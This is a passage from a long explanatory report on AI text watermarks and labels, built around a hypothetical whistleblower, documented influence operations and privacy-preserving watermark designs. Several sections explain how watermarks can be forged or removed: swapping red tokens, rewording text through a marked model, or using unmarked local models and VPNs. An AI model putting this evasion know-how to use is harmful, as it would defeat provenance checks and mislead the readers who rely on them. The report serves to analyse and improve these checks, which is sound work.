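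The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that increase by only 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error makes an effect of more than about two points unlikely. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief in the label doesn't explain the small difference.

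These two experiments suggest that an AI label wouldn't destroy the official's credibility. But readers have to trust the official to believe "I was told to release the money", whereas they can judge an argument for basic income without trusting its author. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that the label had little effect on their messages because they were logical and based on evidence, and say that readers might penalize more personal, human-sounding writing. Their label also described the model as an expert, which a hostile ministry is unlikely to do. Both experiments date from mid-2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

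Labels can also mislead readers about how much AI did. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment in which Altay and Gilardi put AI labels on news headlines. Readers trusted the labelled headlines less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed AI had written the whole text. Readers of the official's account could easily make the same assumption.

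A good label would make readers doubt false texts more than true ones. In early 2024, 433 people in China rated short social-media posts about health and food, some accurate and some false. Labelling a post as AI-generated made accurate posts less believable and false ones more believable. The British and American experiments didn't compare true and false versions of a text, so they can't show whether the same thing happens elsewhere.

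Labels may also affect texts that don't have them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews an experiment on social-media posts with pictures, some of them AI-generated and labelled as such. The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures, but also made participants more sceptical of true ones. Participants also became more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures. If text labels work the same way, a liar who writes without AI would benefit from labels on other people's work.

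A fuller note, saying that a model had changed only the wording and an editor had checked the facts, might seem fairer to the official. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that detailed disclosures in news, covering AI use, human oversight and accountability, made people check sources more often. They also reduced reported trust and subscriptions, although participants said they preferred detail. For the official, more checking could be worth some loss of trust, since her account is true.

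### Dismissing real evidence as AI

People in power have already dismissed real evidence as AI-generated. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed many children. In a Fox News interview that July, a reporter asked President Trump about images that appeared to show fragments of American Tomahawk missiles at the site. Trump replied that the images could be AI-generated. Novak (2026), who recounts the exchange in *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI*, found no evidence that they were. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) discusses the Minab strike and says generative AI offers each side in a war a trade of "documented reality for permanent doubt".

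Clear cases of an authority dismissing written testimony in this way are harder to find, and the Minab claim concerned images. But officials already use anonymity itself to discredit a text. In July 2025, after a news report about an unsigned letter in which military and civilian officials criticised the U.S. defence secretary, the Pentagon's chief spokesman said that they "didn't even have the courage to put their name on the letter" (*Pentagon dismisses report of anonymous letter criticizing Pete Hegseth*, Washington Examiner, 2025). If such a letter were found to be AI-written, a spokesman could go further and suggest that no such officials existed.

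The official is more vulnerable than the photographers in Minab in one respect, because the claim about her account would be partly true. Trump had no evidence that AI had made the images, but the ministry could produce a genuine test result showing that a model had worded her account, and let the public conclude that the model had also invented the facts.

Named writers face similar suspicion, but they can respond. *Nothing to Hide* (2026), by the writing-software company iA, mentions the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, whose book the Académie Goncourt removed from its prize longlist in September 2026 after claims that he had used AI. It adds that a writer can deny the accusation and still have to answer for a detector's score. Orélien can give interviews and describe how he wrote the book. The official could respond through a journalist, but every statement would give the ministry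 more of her writing to analyse.

Her best answer is a fact that others can check. If records show that the minister's office received the audit on 3 March, it doesn't matter who or what worded the sentence saying so. But in the earlier example, she was advised to remove this kind of detail because few people knew it. If she makes the account vaguer to protect herself, the ministry can more easily claim that a machine invented it.

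### How a forged watermark could support the claim

If the official wrote every word herself, the ministry could try to fake a watermark. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) reports that researchers have queried a model repeatedly and learned enough about its watermark to make other text appear watermarked.

Forging a green-list watermark might take few changes. An unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones, and the strict threshold requires 129. A forger who had worked out the lists could reach it by replacing about 29 red tokens with green ones, or roughly one in seven of the text's tokens. Learning the lists would take many queries, though, and forgery would be harder with a method such as Claude's, which doesn't use fixed green and red lists.

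A much easier way, which requires no technical skill, is for someone at the ministry to paste the official's published account into Claude, ask it to reword every sentence slightly, and circulate the result as the original leak. Anthropic's detector would probably find a watermark in that copy. The finding would be correct, but the claim about where the copy came from would be false.

In both cases the forger has to change the words, so the marked copy will differ from the one the official released. A newspaper that kept the file she sent could have it tested and publish the result. An account that first appeared on a messaging channel and spread through copies would be harder to defend, because people might disagree about which version came first.

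The ministry could also announce, without forging anything, that a test had found a watermark. Most readers couldn't check, because few people can run the detector. A newspaper with access to it could, but it would need to know exactly which text the ministry claimed to have tested. Anyone who publishes a result should therefore publish the tested text with it.

### What a mark shows about a writer's contribution

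Even a genuine watermark and an accurate test would not show whether the events in the official's account happened, which is the main thing readers of a leak want to know. Earp and colleagues argue that AI-influenced wording may be a poor measure of how much a person contributed. They write mainly about academic publishing, where the question is who deserves credit, but their argument applies at least as well to leaks.

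CEPA, a think tank, gives the example of an analyst with English as a second language who researches a subject for a week, checks the evidence and has AI make the prose sound natural. The thinking in the report is entirely the analyst's, though the model may have chosen every word. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes someone who has Claude write a whole text, swaps in a few synonyms and passes the watermark test. A test for AI wording would therefore flag the analyst but not the second person, who contributed almost nothing.

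Earp and colleagues also cite Räz's concern that commercial tests could give AI companies too much power to settle disputes about authorship. In the official's case, the company that reworded her account would also hold the only key for testing it. Even if the company were honest, neither she nor the ministry could have the watermark checked independently.

The usual reply is that readers still have an interest in knowing. *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. This explains why people want some warning, though it doesn't mean that a quarter of AI-generated content is false, since fact-checkers choose suspicious material. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) says that Anthropic's watermark "solves the wrong provenance problem"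 but still supports building in transparency.

Readers also have reason to care about rewording in particular, because a model can change the facts as well as the style. In *GPTZero founder*, Cui describes the outrage among *Financial Times* readers when the paper disclosed that a Harvard professor had used AI to condense a column, and argues that invented claims are the more serious problem. Cui co-founded a company that sells AI detection, so he stands to gain if readers are worried. But in the peer-review experiments, models did add content while polishing, so a reader who knows that a model reworded an accusation has good reason to ask whether anyone compared the new version with the original.

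Some defenders of marking go further and put the responsibility on the writer. A commenter quoted by Monash Lens says that the only reason not to want watermarks is "to lie to people". The official is a counterexample, since she wants to hide her identity from her employer, not deceive readers about the audit. CREATe, a university research centre, more practically advises anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy to avoid using Claude at all. The official can follow this advice by using a local model, but that is harder for an exile who needs a good translation from a language that small models handle badly.

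iA suggests that writers declare exactly which words came from AI and treat them like quotations. This would suit a novelist or a student, but it would show the ministry which sentences were still in the official's own style and therefore worth comparing with her memos. She could instead publish a general note saying that a model had reworded the whole account to protect its author, and that the facts were the author's own. The note would tell readers little that a good detector wouldn't, and it would make the ministry's announcement of an AI verdict old news.

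## Who gains from marking text and who gains from disguising it?

Marking text mostly helps institutions that handle a lot of ordinary writing, such as schools and publishers. It does less against organised disinformation, because the people behind it can use models without watermarks, and much of what they publish isn't AI-written. Disguising text helps both whistleblowers and propagandists, but whistleblowers depend on it more, because investigators have mostly traced propagandists through their accounts, websites and chatbot records rather than their prose.

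### Who gains from marks

Schools have one of the better cases for marking AI text. A student who pastes in a chatbot's essay submits a long text with its watermark intact, and the school can ask the student about a flag before acting on it. But a watermark won't expose an essay the student paid a friend to write, and Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, object that passing off work as one's own is the same deception with or without AI.

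A mark is most useful to publishers and fact-checkers when someone presents a document as an untouched original. Suppose a "leaked" ministry letter dated 2019 has Claude's watermark. Claude had no watermark before August 2026, so someone must have used it to write or reword the letter since then. This argument doesn't apply to the official's own account, because she presents it as a new text.

With most other texts, a mark doesn't help much in deciding what to believe or publish. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that communications teams' press releases may carry an AI mark even if people drafted them and Claude only tidied, translated or formatted them. A newspaper that rejected every marked submission would reject these releases along with fabricated submissions.

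Social media platforms would like to label AI text automatically, but EFF describes a dilemma over who can run the detector. If anyone can, people who want to remove a watermark can keep editing until the detector no longer finds it. If only the AI company can, a platform has to send that company every post it wants to check, and people may have to hand over private messages.

Marking text gives AI developers a way to comply with EU law and to keep their models' output out of new training data. They may lose some customers to local models.

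One government may want text marked so it can expose foreign propaganda, and another so it can find out which of its officials use Claude. Readers benefit only if someone with access to a detector tells them the result, and that may make them trust true texts less, as well as false ones.

### Who gains from disguise

A Russian exile who wanted to hide her origins might ask a chatbot to remove any sign that a Russian speaker wrote her text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes people in Russia who gave ChatGPT almost exactly this instruction while promoting a supposed research institute on social media. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that Iranian operators, prompting mostly in Persian, had ChatGPT improve long articles for foreign publications. An Iranian exile's request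 for help with an English statement could look much the same.

The exile and the Iranian operators differ in what they did with the text. She publishes her own views under one pen name or none, while they invented seven journalists. A provider that sees only a single request to improve some English can't tell these uses apart.

Disguise also deprives readers and investigators of clues. One article on the supposed institute's website called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably translated the article by machine from a Slavic language. A good language model would probably have translated the phrase correctly and removed that clue.

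Some propagandists impersonate whistleblowers. According to the security company Recorded Future's report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), CopyCop, a Russian network that runs fake news websites, publishes fake interviews in which supposed insiders make accusations against Western politicians. The more such interviews readers see, the more reason they have to doubt an official who is a real whistleblower.

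Still, disguise helps her more than it helps CopyCop. She publishes one account, so her style may be among the few clues to her identity. CopyCop has to register websites, run servers and get people to share its stories, and rewriting doesn't hide any of that. Recorded Future found groups of CopyCop sites sharing servers and at least 43 throwaway email addresses that the operators used to register French sites. It also found two influencers who shared related articles within 20 minutes of each other, using the same script word for word.

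This comparison is limited because researchers can study only the campaigns that somebody caught. An operation that disguised both its writing and its infrastructure might never appear in a report.

### What models did in documented campaigns

The table covers seven influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. The first six come from OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned, including *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (8 October 2026). OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to rate how far campaigns spread. A Category 3 campaign has spread to several communities on several platforms, and a Category 4 campaign has reached mainstream media.

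| Campaign and date of report | What the model did | How investigators traced it | What a watermark in ChatGPT could have marked | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian front organisation in Latin America, Oct 2026 | Wrote internal reports, fake leaked documents and audio scripts | The operators' prompts and internal reports | Longer fake documents, but not the organisation's research | 5 |
| Iranian fake journalists, Oct 2026 | Improved articles; wrote pitches and comments | ChatGPT activity and articles under the seven false names | Articles, if ChatGPT changed enough of the wording | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
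| Supposed research institute, Aug 2026 | Wrote promotional posts and replies | AI-written posts that led to its website | Longer posts, but not the website's articles | Low 3 |
| Russian "Rybar" network, Feb 2026 | Translated and wrote posts and comments | Exact matches between ChatGPT's output and online posts | Longer posts; comments only if tested together | High 3 |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" articles in Africa, Feb 2026 | Wrote long articles and Facebook posts | A match with a published article, and no sign that Godsin exists | The long articles | Low 4 |
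| Campaigns by Chinese law enforcement, Feb 2026 | Edited status reports | Reports that matched online activity | None of the public posts OpenAI found | Very few views for the posts found |
| CopyCop, Sept 2025 | Rewrote news articles for fake sites | Shared servers, website registrations and leftover model text | Nothing, because it used its own servers | High engagement for some targeted stories |

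Probably none of this text had a watermark. OpenAI didn't announce its textGrain watermark until 5 October 2026, so it could have marked at most some of the last Iranian texts. CopyCop ran its own models, and models run that way usually don't add a watermark.

A watermark would have missed most of the operation that spread furthest, a Russian front called the Social Research Center. Its employees in Latin America apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that they produced most of the center's original content. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

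The campaign was most effective when it persuaded other people to repeat a false story. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a fake audio clip in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The operators also claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the local education authority, to tell them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, but warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

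A watermark might have helped more against the Iranians. OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. An editor with a detector could have tested a submission, but a positive result would have shown only that an unfamiliar freelancer had used ChatGPT, as many honest ones do. Asking the supposed journalist for a video call or the name of an earlier employer would have been a better test.

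The same applies to "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appeared on 53 articles online and who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. An editor could have run the same searches in a few minutes without knowing how the articles were written.

### Why some posts spread and others don't

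The clearest measurement comes from the Rybar network, where a user produced seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Since the same model had written both tweets at the same time, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

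Six tweets are a small sample, but other cases fit the pattern. The Iranian operators' articles reached Category 4 because real outlets published them, while their social media comments stayed at Category 2. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. It found that those that got content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said in 2024 that AI doesn't help operators with their main challenge, distribution (KQED).

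CopyCop uses AI text largely as filler that makes its websites look like real newsrooms. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found in 2024 that the network's new AI-generated content had spread little or not at all on social media, and that people had probably written its targeted stories. Of the 35 American sites the company identified in 2025, only six had published original CopyCop stories or appeared on social media, while the other 29 were republishing news.

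A watermark on the filler could have helped researchers recognise the sites as fakes, but it wouldn't have shown which story was false. The stories that spread also came with forged documents and deepfake videos, a problem that marking prose doesn't address.

Text doesn't have to be AI-written or even false to deceive. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the supposed research institute's website and found 34 were copied from elsewhere. One was a genuine academic article on the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor under the wrong professor's name. Even if a person had written every sentence and all of them were accurate, the page would still have misled readers about who was behind the institute. The official's reworded account, by contrast, is true even though a model worded it.

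### The selection problem

A watermark covers only people who use a provider that adds one and who don't remove it. Most of them have no reason to avoid it, but an operator does. The people a watermark identifies may therefore include few of those it was meant to catch.

Suppose a political forum contains 10,000 AI-worded posts, 9,500 by ordinary people and 500 by operators of fake accounts. Assume that 90% of the ordinary posts come from models with watermarks, but only 20% of the operators' posts do, and that the test finds every mark:

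| | Ordinary people | Operators | Operators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked posts | 8,550 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Unmarked posts | 950 | 400 | 30% |
| All AI-worded posts | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

In this example, a watermarked post is less likely to have come from an operator. The suspicious posts are those that an AI-text detector flags but that have no watermark. If the official followed the safer course and used a local model, her account would fall into the same group as most of the propaganda.

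The result depends on how many operators avoid marks. If 90% of operators' posts also had a watermark, operators would make up 5% of both marked and unmarked posts, and the mark would not help identify them. Nobody knows what share of operators avoid marks. OpenAI has caught many operators using ChatGPT, but it can see only its own customers, and almost none of them had a watermark to avoid.

CopyCop shows that a determined operator can avoid hosted models. Recorded Future believes that CopyCop uses an uncensored version of Llama 3, whose weights Meta published, on servers that Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to fund. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs CopyCop's sites, had complained that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news. That complaint, rather than concern about watermarks, seems to explain the choice.

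ChatGPT's watermark is on by default only in the EU, so an operator who prefers ChatGPT might be able to avoid it just by using a VPN server in another region. The Russian operators were already using VPNs to hide their location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. Operators can also pass text from one company's model to another's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that they increasingly seem to be using several models.

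Before the major chatbots had watermarks, EFF predicted that people would use unmarked models to reword marked text, and argued that a state campaign is "unlikely to be so polite as to watermark its output". Mozilla (2024) evaluated seven ways of disclosing AI content and reached a similar judgement, rating the most popular methods "Low" or "Fair".

Providers could also try to watermark text from local models. The Council on Foreign Relations describes research on building watermarks into published weights so that the mark survives some editing of the output. An operator could still choose an older model without a watermark, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

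### The case for marking anyway

The European Commission argues that marking reduces risk, which it can do without stopping determined operators. IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, explains that the transparency rules help people recognise when AI has generated or altered content, which makes deception and manipulation less likely. EFF concedes that watermarks may help people understand content that others share without meaning to deceive.

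Many operators are careless, and some use hosted models even when they have an alternative. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT in a campaign against American data centres. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI called it "ironic" that the operators had chosen American AI over Chinese models. OpenAI put the campaign in Category 1, the lowest category.

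Others try to hide their use of AI by changing the style of the text. The user behind the Godsin articles asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes and write like a human journalist. In one article, someone removed the em-dashes afterwards and left the text garbled. Neither change would have been enough to remove a watermark, because the software adds it whatever the prompt asks for.

Pushing operators towards local models could also make their work worse. One CopyCop article ended with the model's note that its rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. Another contained an apology that the source text was "not entirely clear". Recorded Future thinks such mistakes happen because removing a model's safeguards can make it follow instructions less reliably. However, Llama 3 dates from 2024, and operators can now download much better models, so the loss of quality is probably smaller now.

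A watermark could also help outsiders group texts. OpenAI connected the Rybar posts because it had ChatGPT's output and could search for exact matches online. Independent researchers don't have those records, but some can use a watermark detector. A single tweet is too short to test, but a suspected network's tweets can be tested together.

If a green-list watermark makes 60% of tokens green instead of 50%, a 30-token tweet would have 18 green tokens on average, for a z-score of only 1.1. Twenty of these tweets combined would average 360 green tokens out of 600, for a z-score of 4.9, which is above the strict threshold of 4. A provider that follows the EU code can leave outputs under 200 tokens unmarked, so combining tweets would work only if the provider marks short replies anyway or the operators generate their tweets in longer batches, as the Rybar user may have done.

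The researchers must choose which tweets to combine before testing them, because someone who tries enough combinations will eventually find one that passes by chance. If all users share a key, posts by 20 exiles who have Claude translate them would pass as easily as posts by one propagandist with 20 accounts, so the researchers would still need other evidence that one person ran the accounts.

No watermark led investigators to an operation or made an operator give up in any of these seven cases. The case for marking text as a remedy for disinformation therefore rests on the probable behavior of careless operators. The evidence for provider records is stronger, since OpenAI used them to expose six of the seven operations, but those records can also expose the official.

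Lisinska and Castro recommend voluntary labels that show where content came from, whether a person or a model made it, instead of marks that only identify AI content. Readers may believe harmful content if someone removes its AI mark, but removing a mark of authenticity from safe content does little harm. A newspaper therefore has a reason to keep its label, but an anonymous writer may have no safe label to add.

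### When the state is the operator

The Chinese case in OpenAI's February 2026 report reverses the usual argument for marking, because the operators were targeting dissidents. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forging documents, impersonating American officials and abusing platforms' complaint systems to report dissidents' accounts.

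The reports also mentioned local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models with published weights. ChatGPT refused when the user asked it to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway. It achieved very little, and none of the YouTube videos OpenAI checked had more than four views. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

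If Claude watermarked its text and Qwen did not, a dissident in exile who had Claude translate a post would publish marked text, while people running fake accounts to attack the dissident could avoid the mark by using Qwen. Anyone who relied on the watermark would conclude that AI had helped the dissident and find no sign that it had helped the attackers. The attackers could then cite the watermark when they reported the dissident's account as fake.

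## Can a watermark be built that does not expose individual writers?

A provider can build a watermark that never identifies an account. But any watermark that reliably marks a single text still shows that the writer used that provider's model, which can be enough to expose her in a small group. A design from November 2026 avoids this by revealing very little about any one text. It can estimate how much of a large collection came from a model, but it can't flag a single article, so it probably wouldn't satisfy EU law.

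### One key for everyone, or one for each group

The simplest safeguard is for a provider to use one key for all its users and embed no message. Then neither the provider nor a classifier like the one Aremu and colleagues trained can use the watermark to tell accounts apart.

With a watermark key shared by all users, the provider cannot trace abuse from the text alone. If a fraudster's messages turn up on another service, the watermark shows only that the provider's model was involved, and the provider has to search its records for the account. Anyone who steals the key can also test every user's texts for the watermark.

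One compromise is to give each group of users its own key, but the mark then identifies the group. A key for each country could show which country an exile was writing from. A key for each business customer would endanger the official if she used her ministry's account, because a match would prove that the text came from the ministry's service.

### Changing keys and separating them from accounts

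A provider that wants a key for each account can limit the damage by changing the keys often. If a dissident's key changes every month, an outsider has only four or five weekly columns from which to learn its pattern, far too few for the classifier described earlier. However, as Aremu and colleagues point out, this works only if the observer can't tell which new key replaced which old one, and the provider can tell unless it deletes the old keys.

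EU rules seem to discourage deletion. The Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues lets a company retire a detector only if the replacement can still detect text that the company marked earlier. If a company stops offering its own detector without replacing it, for example because it closes, it must give the detector to the market surveillance authorities. The authorities would learn only whether the company's model was involved if its users shared a key, but they might be able to tell former users apart if the users had separate keys.

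Changing a shared key too often can also expose writers. If the key changes every day, the key that matches a text shows the day the model produced it, and the ministry can check who was using the service that day. A key that changes once a year shows only the year. Testing a text against a year of daily keys also gives 365 chances of a false match, so the test needs a stricter threshold.

As another safeguard, an independent body could hold the list that matches keys to accounts. A curious employee or a thief at the provider would then have the keys without the names. A court could still order both organisations to cooperate, and once an authority knows which key belongs to a writer, it can recognise her later texts until the key changes. The independent body could reduce this risk by answering questions about single texts without handing over the key. Aremu and colleagues recommend limits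 on keys and access but haven't tested them. A provider that uses a single shared key has no such list to protect.

### Who may test a text

Even a shared key can harm the official if her ministry can use the detector. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is public and reads the signed metadata in files, but it doesn't check text. The groups listed earlier, which include both news media and law enforcement, can apply for access to Anthropic's separate text detector.

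Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* sets narrower rules for access to a portal that checks images, audio and video. Applicants must be active journalists or verification professionals and apply from a corporate email address. Similar rules for text would exclude many investigators, but they would also exclude an exiled journalist who works alone.

A company that follows the EU Code can't exclude the police from its text detector in this way. Bontcheva and colleagues require "appropriate access controls and safeguards" for expert users, including law enforcement, but they don't require a warrant. To prevent attacks, the Code encourages limits on how often people can query a detector, but expert users get unlimited free tests.

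Companies could still add their own rules. They could require a state body to name the requester and the case, and to get a judge's approval, before testing an anonymous text. They could also publish the number of tests by each type of user, as some already do for government data requests. Aremu and colleagues want similar limits on tracing texts to accounts, and a way for affected users to object. An anonymous writer can hardly object in person, so a press-freedom group would need the right to object for her.

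The company needs a log to enforce such rules, but the log can expose a source. Suppose it stores a hash of every tested text, and a newspaper tests the official's account a week before publishing it unchanged. Anyone who later gets the log can hash the published text, find the matching entry, and learn which newspaper had the text and when. The log should therefore record who ran each test, when and why, but nothing computed from the text. The Code lets companies keep minimal data of this kind, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse.

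The person who ran the test can safely keep more information. Under the Code, they can download a signed result with a hash of the tested text, the time and an identifier for the detector. If the ministry announced that it had found a watermark, journalists could ask for this record and use the hash to check whether the ministry had tested the newspaper's version or an altered copy.

### Testing a text without showing it to the provider

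Most detectors run on the provider's servers, so a newspaper has to upload the leak and trust the answer. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, describe a way to avoid both for a watermark of the green-list type:

1. The provider publishes a signed record that commits it to one secret key, without revealing the key, and specifies the exact test.
2. The newspaper's software pairs each token with the tokens before it, scrambles every pair with a random number and sends the scrambled pairs to the provider.
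3. The provider applies its key to them without being able to read them, and returns the results with a proof that it used the right key.
4. The newspaper's software unscrambles the results, counts the green tokens and calculates the verdict itself.

The provider learns the text's approximate length but nothing about its content. It can refuse to answer, but the software detects any false answer. In tests, the method detected 99.4% of 200-token marked texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones. Paraphrasing substantially weakened this and every other method in the comparison.

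The published record could also help outsiders check a provider's promise that all its users share a key. They could generate texts from many accounts and test them against the one key in the record. Texts marked only with a different key would fail the test. Passing wouldn't rule out a second, secret watermark in the same text.

A provider that can't read the texts submitted to its detector can't notice that a ministry is using the detector to investigate leaks. Luan and colleagues show that someone without the key can use the detector's answers to assemble a text that passes the test, so a hostile user could forge a watermark.

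For an account that is already public, privacy matters less than proof that the test was run honestly. *PVMark* (2025) lets the holder of a key prove that it ran the test correctly without revealing the key, and it works with SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark. If the ministry and a newspaper disagreed about the official's published account, the provider could settle the matter with a proof that anyone could check.

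*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) goes further and proposes that a trusted third party judge texts without the key. That would stop a provider from misreporting results, but it might also help people whom the provider had refused.

A fully public detector lets people check a text without trusting or asking anyone. But publishing the key of an ordinary watermark would help people forge or remove the mark. In *DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the provider instead signs a short message and lists it in a registry. Anyone can then test whether a text's wording matches a listed message. With 30 prompts for each condition, the test accepted every unaltered marked text and at least 29 of 30 after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse. It accepted none of the unmarked texts.

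The signature prevents anyone from adding a message that the provider never approved. But if the scoring of words is fully public, a forger may be able to write text that matches an approved message. Testers could also see from the registry whether the provider had listed one message for everyone or a separate one for each account. The drawback for the official is that her ministry could test her account as often as it liked without leaving a record.

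All these designs protect the text during a test or make the result more trustworthy, but if the result is positive, the ministry still learns whose model she used.

### Hiding one answer in a survey

Han and Hashimoto's *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) tries to avoid exposing individual writers by weakening the evidence in each text. It borrows from randomised response, a method the statistician Stanley Warner published in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions.

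Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they have used illegal drugs, and 200 have. Each person consults a private randomising device that tells them to answer truthfully 73.1% of the time and to give the opposite answer otherwise. About 146 of the 200 users will say yes, and so will about 215 of the other 800 people. A yes therefore proves little about any one person. But the researcher knows how often the device causes a false answer and can work backwards from the total:

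estimated share = (share of yes answers − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269)

With 361 yes answers, the estimate is (0.361 − 0.269) / 0.462, or about 20%, which is correct.

This survey satisfies local differential privacy, a form of the guarantee described earlier for disguising drafts. "Local" means that each person randomizes their answer before anyone collects it, so they don't have to trust the researcher with the truth. A user is about 2.7 times as likely as a non-user to say yes, which is *e*^ε with the privacy budget ε set to 1.

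### How the Red-Green Sequence watermark works

In the watermark of Han and Hashimoto, the secret is whether a text came from the marked model. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model would write the text *y* without a watermark, and *q*(*y*) the probability that it does so with one. For every text and every key, the method guarantees:

*e*^(−ε) × *p*(*y*) ≤ *q*(*y*) ≤ *e*^ε × *p*(*y*)

SynthID-Text's guarantee holds only on average over keys, so someone with the key can see a strong pattern. The new guarantee holds even for that person.

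A standard green-list watermark can't easily avoid exposing individual writers, because it colours every token and so leaves hundreds of small clues in a long text. The Red-Green Sequence watermark, or RGS, gives the whole text one colour. Software combines the text with a secret key to calculate a number that looks random, and labels the text green if the number falls below a threshold. With the threshold in the middle, about half of all possible texts are green. A text always has the same colour under the same key.

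The provider then makes green texts a little more common. The model writes a complete answer, and the software sends it to the user if it is green. If it is red, the software sends it with probability *e*^(−ε), which is 37% when ε is 1, and otherwise discards it and has the model write another. To avoid an endless search, the software accepts the last permitted attempt, the 20th in the experiments, whatever its colour.

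Out of 1,000 first attempts at ε = 1, about 500 are green and go to users, along with 184 of the 500 red ones. Green answers make up 500/684, or 73.1%, of those accepted, and later attempts have the same proportions. The model writes about 1.5 answers for each one it delivers, so the method needs more computation than an ordinary watermark, which adds almost none. Han and Hashimoto also describe a stronger version that compares many complete answers at once, but it needs far more computation.

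Suppose that 10% of the texts on a forum came from the marked model, so the odds that any one text did are 1:9. Under the guarantee at ε = 1, a text's mark can multiply those odds by at most 2.7, which would raise the probability from 10% to about 23%. In the version described here, a green result raises the probability only to 14%, because half of all unmarked texts are green too. A red result lowers it to about 6%.

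An analyst with the key can still estimate the share of marked texts in a collection:

estimated share = (share of green texts − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5)

If 54.6% of the texts are green, the estimate is 0.046/0.231, or about 20%. The analyst still can't say which ones they are.

### How accurate the estimates are

Han and Hashimoto tested RGS with four small open models, on collections where they knew how many texts had the mark. With 2,000 passages and ε = 1, the mean squared error was 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. In a harder test with only 100 essays on a single topic, they loosened the privacy budget to ε = 2, and the typical error was about 11 percentage points. Results for computer code were worse.

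An error of 4 points matters little if half the texts have the mark, but a lot if only 5% do. By the same formula, an analyst would need about 47,000 texts to get a standard error of 1 point at ε = 1. The method could therefore work for a large forum or a journal publisher, but not for a small exile newspaper.

Collecting more texts doesn't remove every error. If the model has only one sensible answer and that answer is red, discarding it produces the same answer again. The share of marked texts that are green then tends to fall below 73.1%, and the estimate comes out too low. Raising the threshold so that more than half of all possible texts are green reduces this error, but makes estimates from small collections noisier.

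Repeated text can also distort the estimate. Suppose a collection has 2,000 unmarked posts, including 300 copies of one press release that happens to be green. The green share would be about 57.5%, and the formula would give a marked share of one third. The analyst should therefore count each distinct text once.

The unmarked texts in these experiments also came from language models. The method should work with human writing too, because people choose their words without knowing the key, but the experiments didn't test it.

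### One leak and a year of columns

The protection is considerable for the official, who publishes one account. In the earlier example, where only five of the 50 suspects used the provider, the probability that she was the author was 43% with an ordinary watermark, even after rewriting. With RGS at ε = 1, a green result would put it at about 8%, slightly above the 6% it would have been with no watermark.

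However, RGS can't hide the clues that a text's wording contains. If the ministry can use a leading model to identify the company from those clues, as Desai and colleagues did, it doesn't need the watermark.

A dissident with a weekly column gets much less protection, because the evidence adds up with each column. The table shows what an observer with the key would conclude if a typical number of tokens were green. The observer assumes that either all the columns under a pen name have the mark or none do, and starts from a 10% probability that they do.

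| Columns published | Green columns | Probability that the columns have the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14% |
| 12 | 9 | 35% |
| 26 | 19 | 66% |
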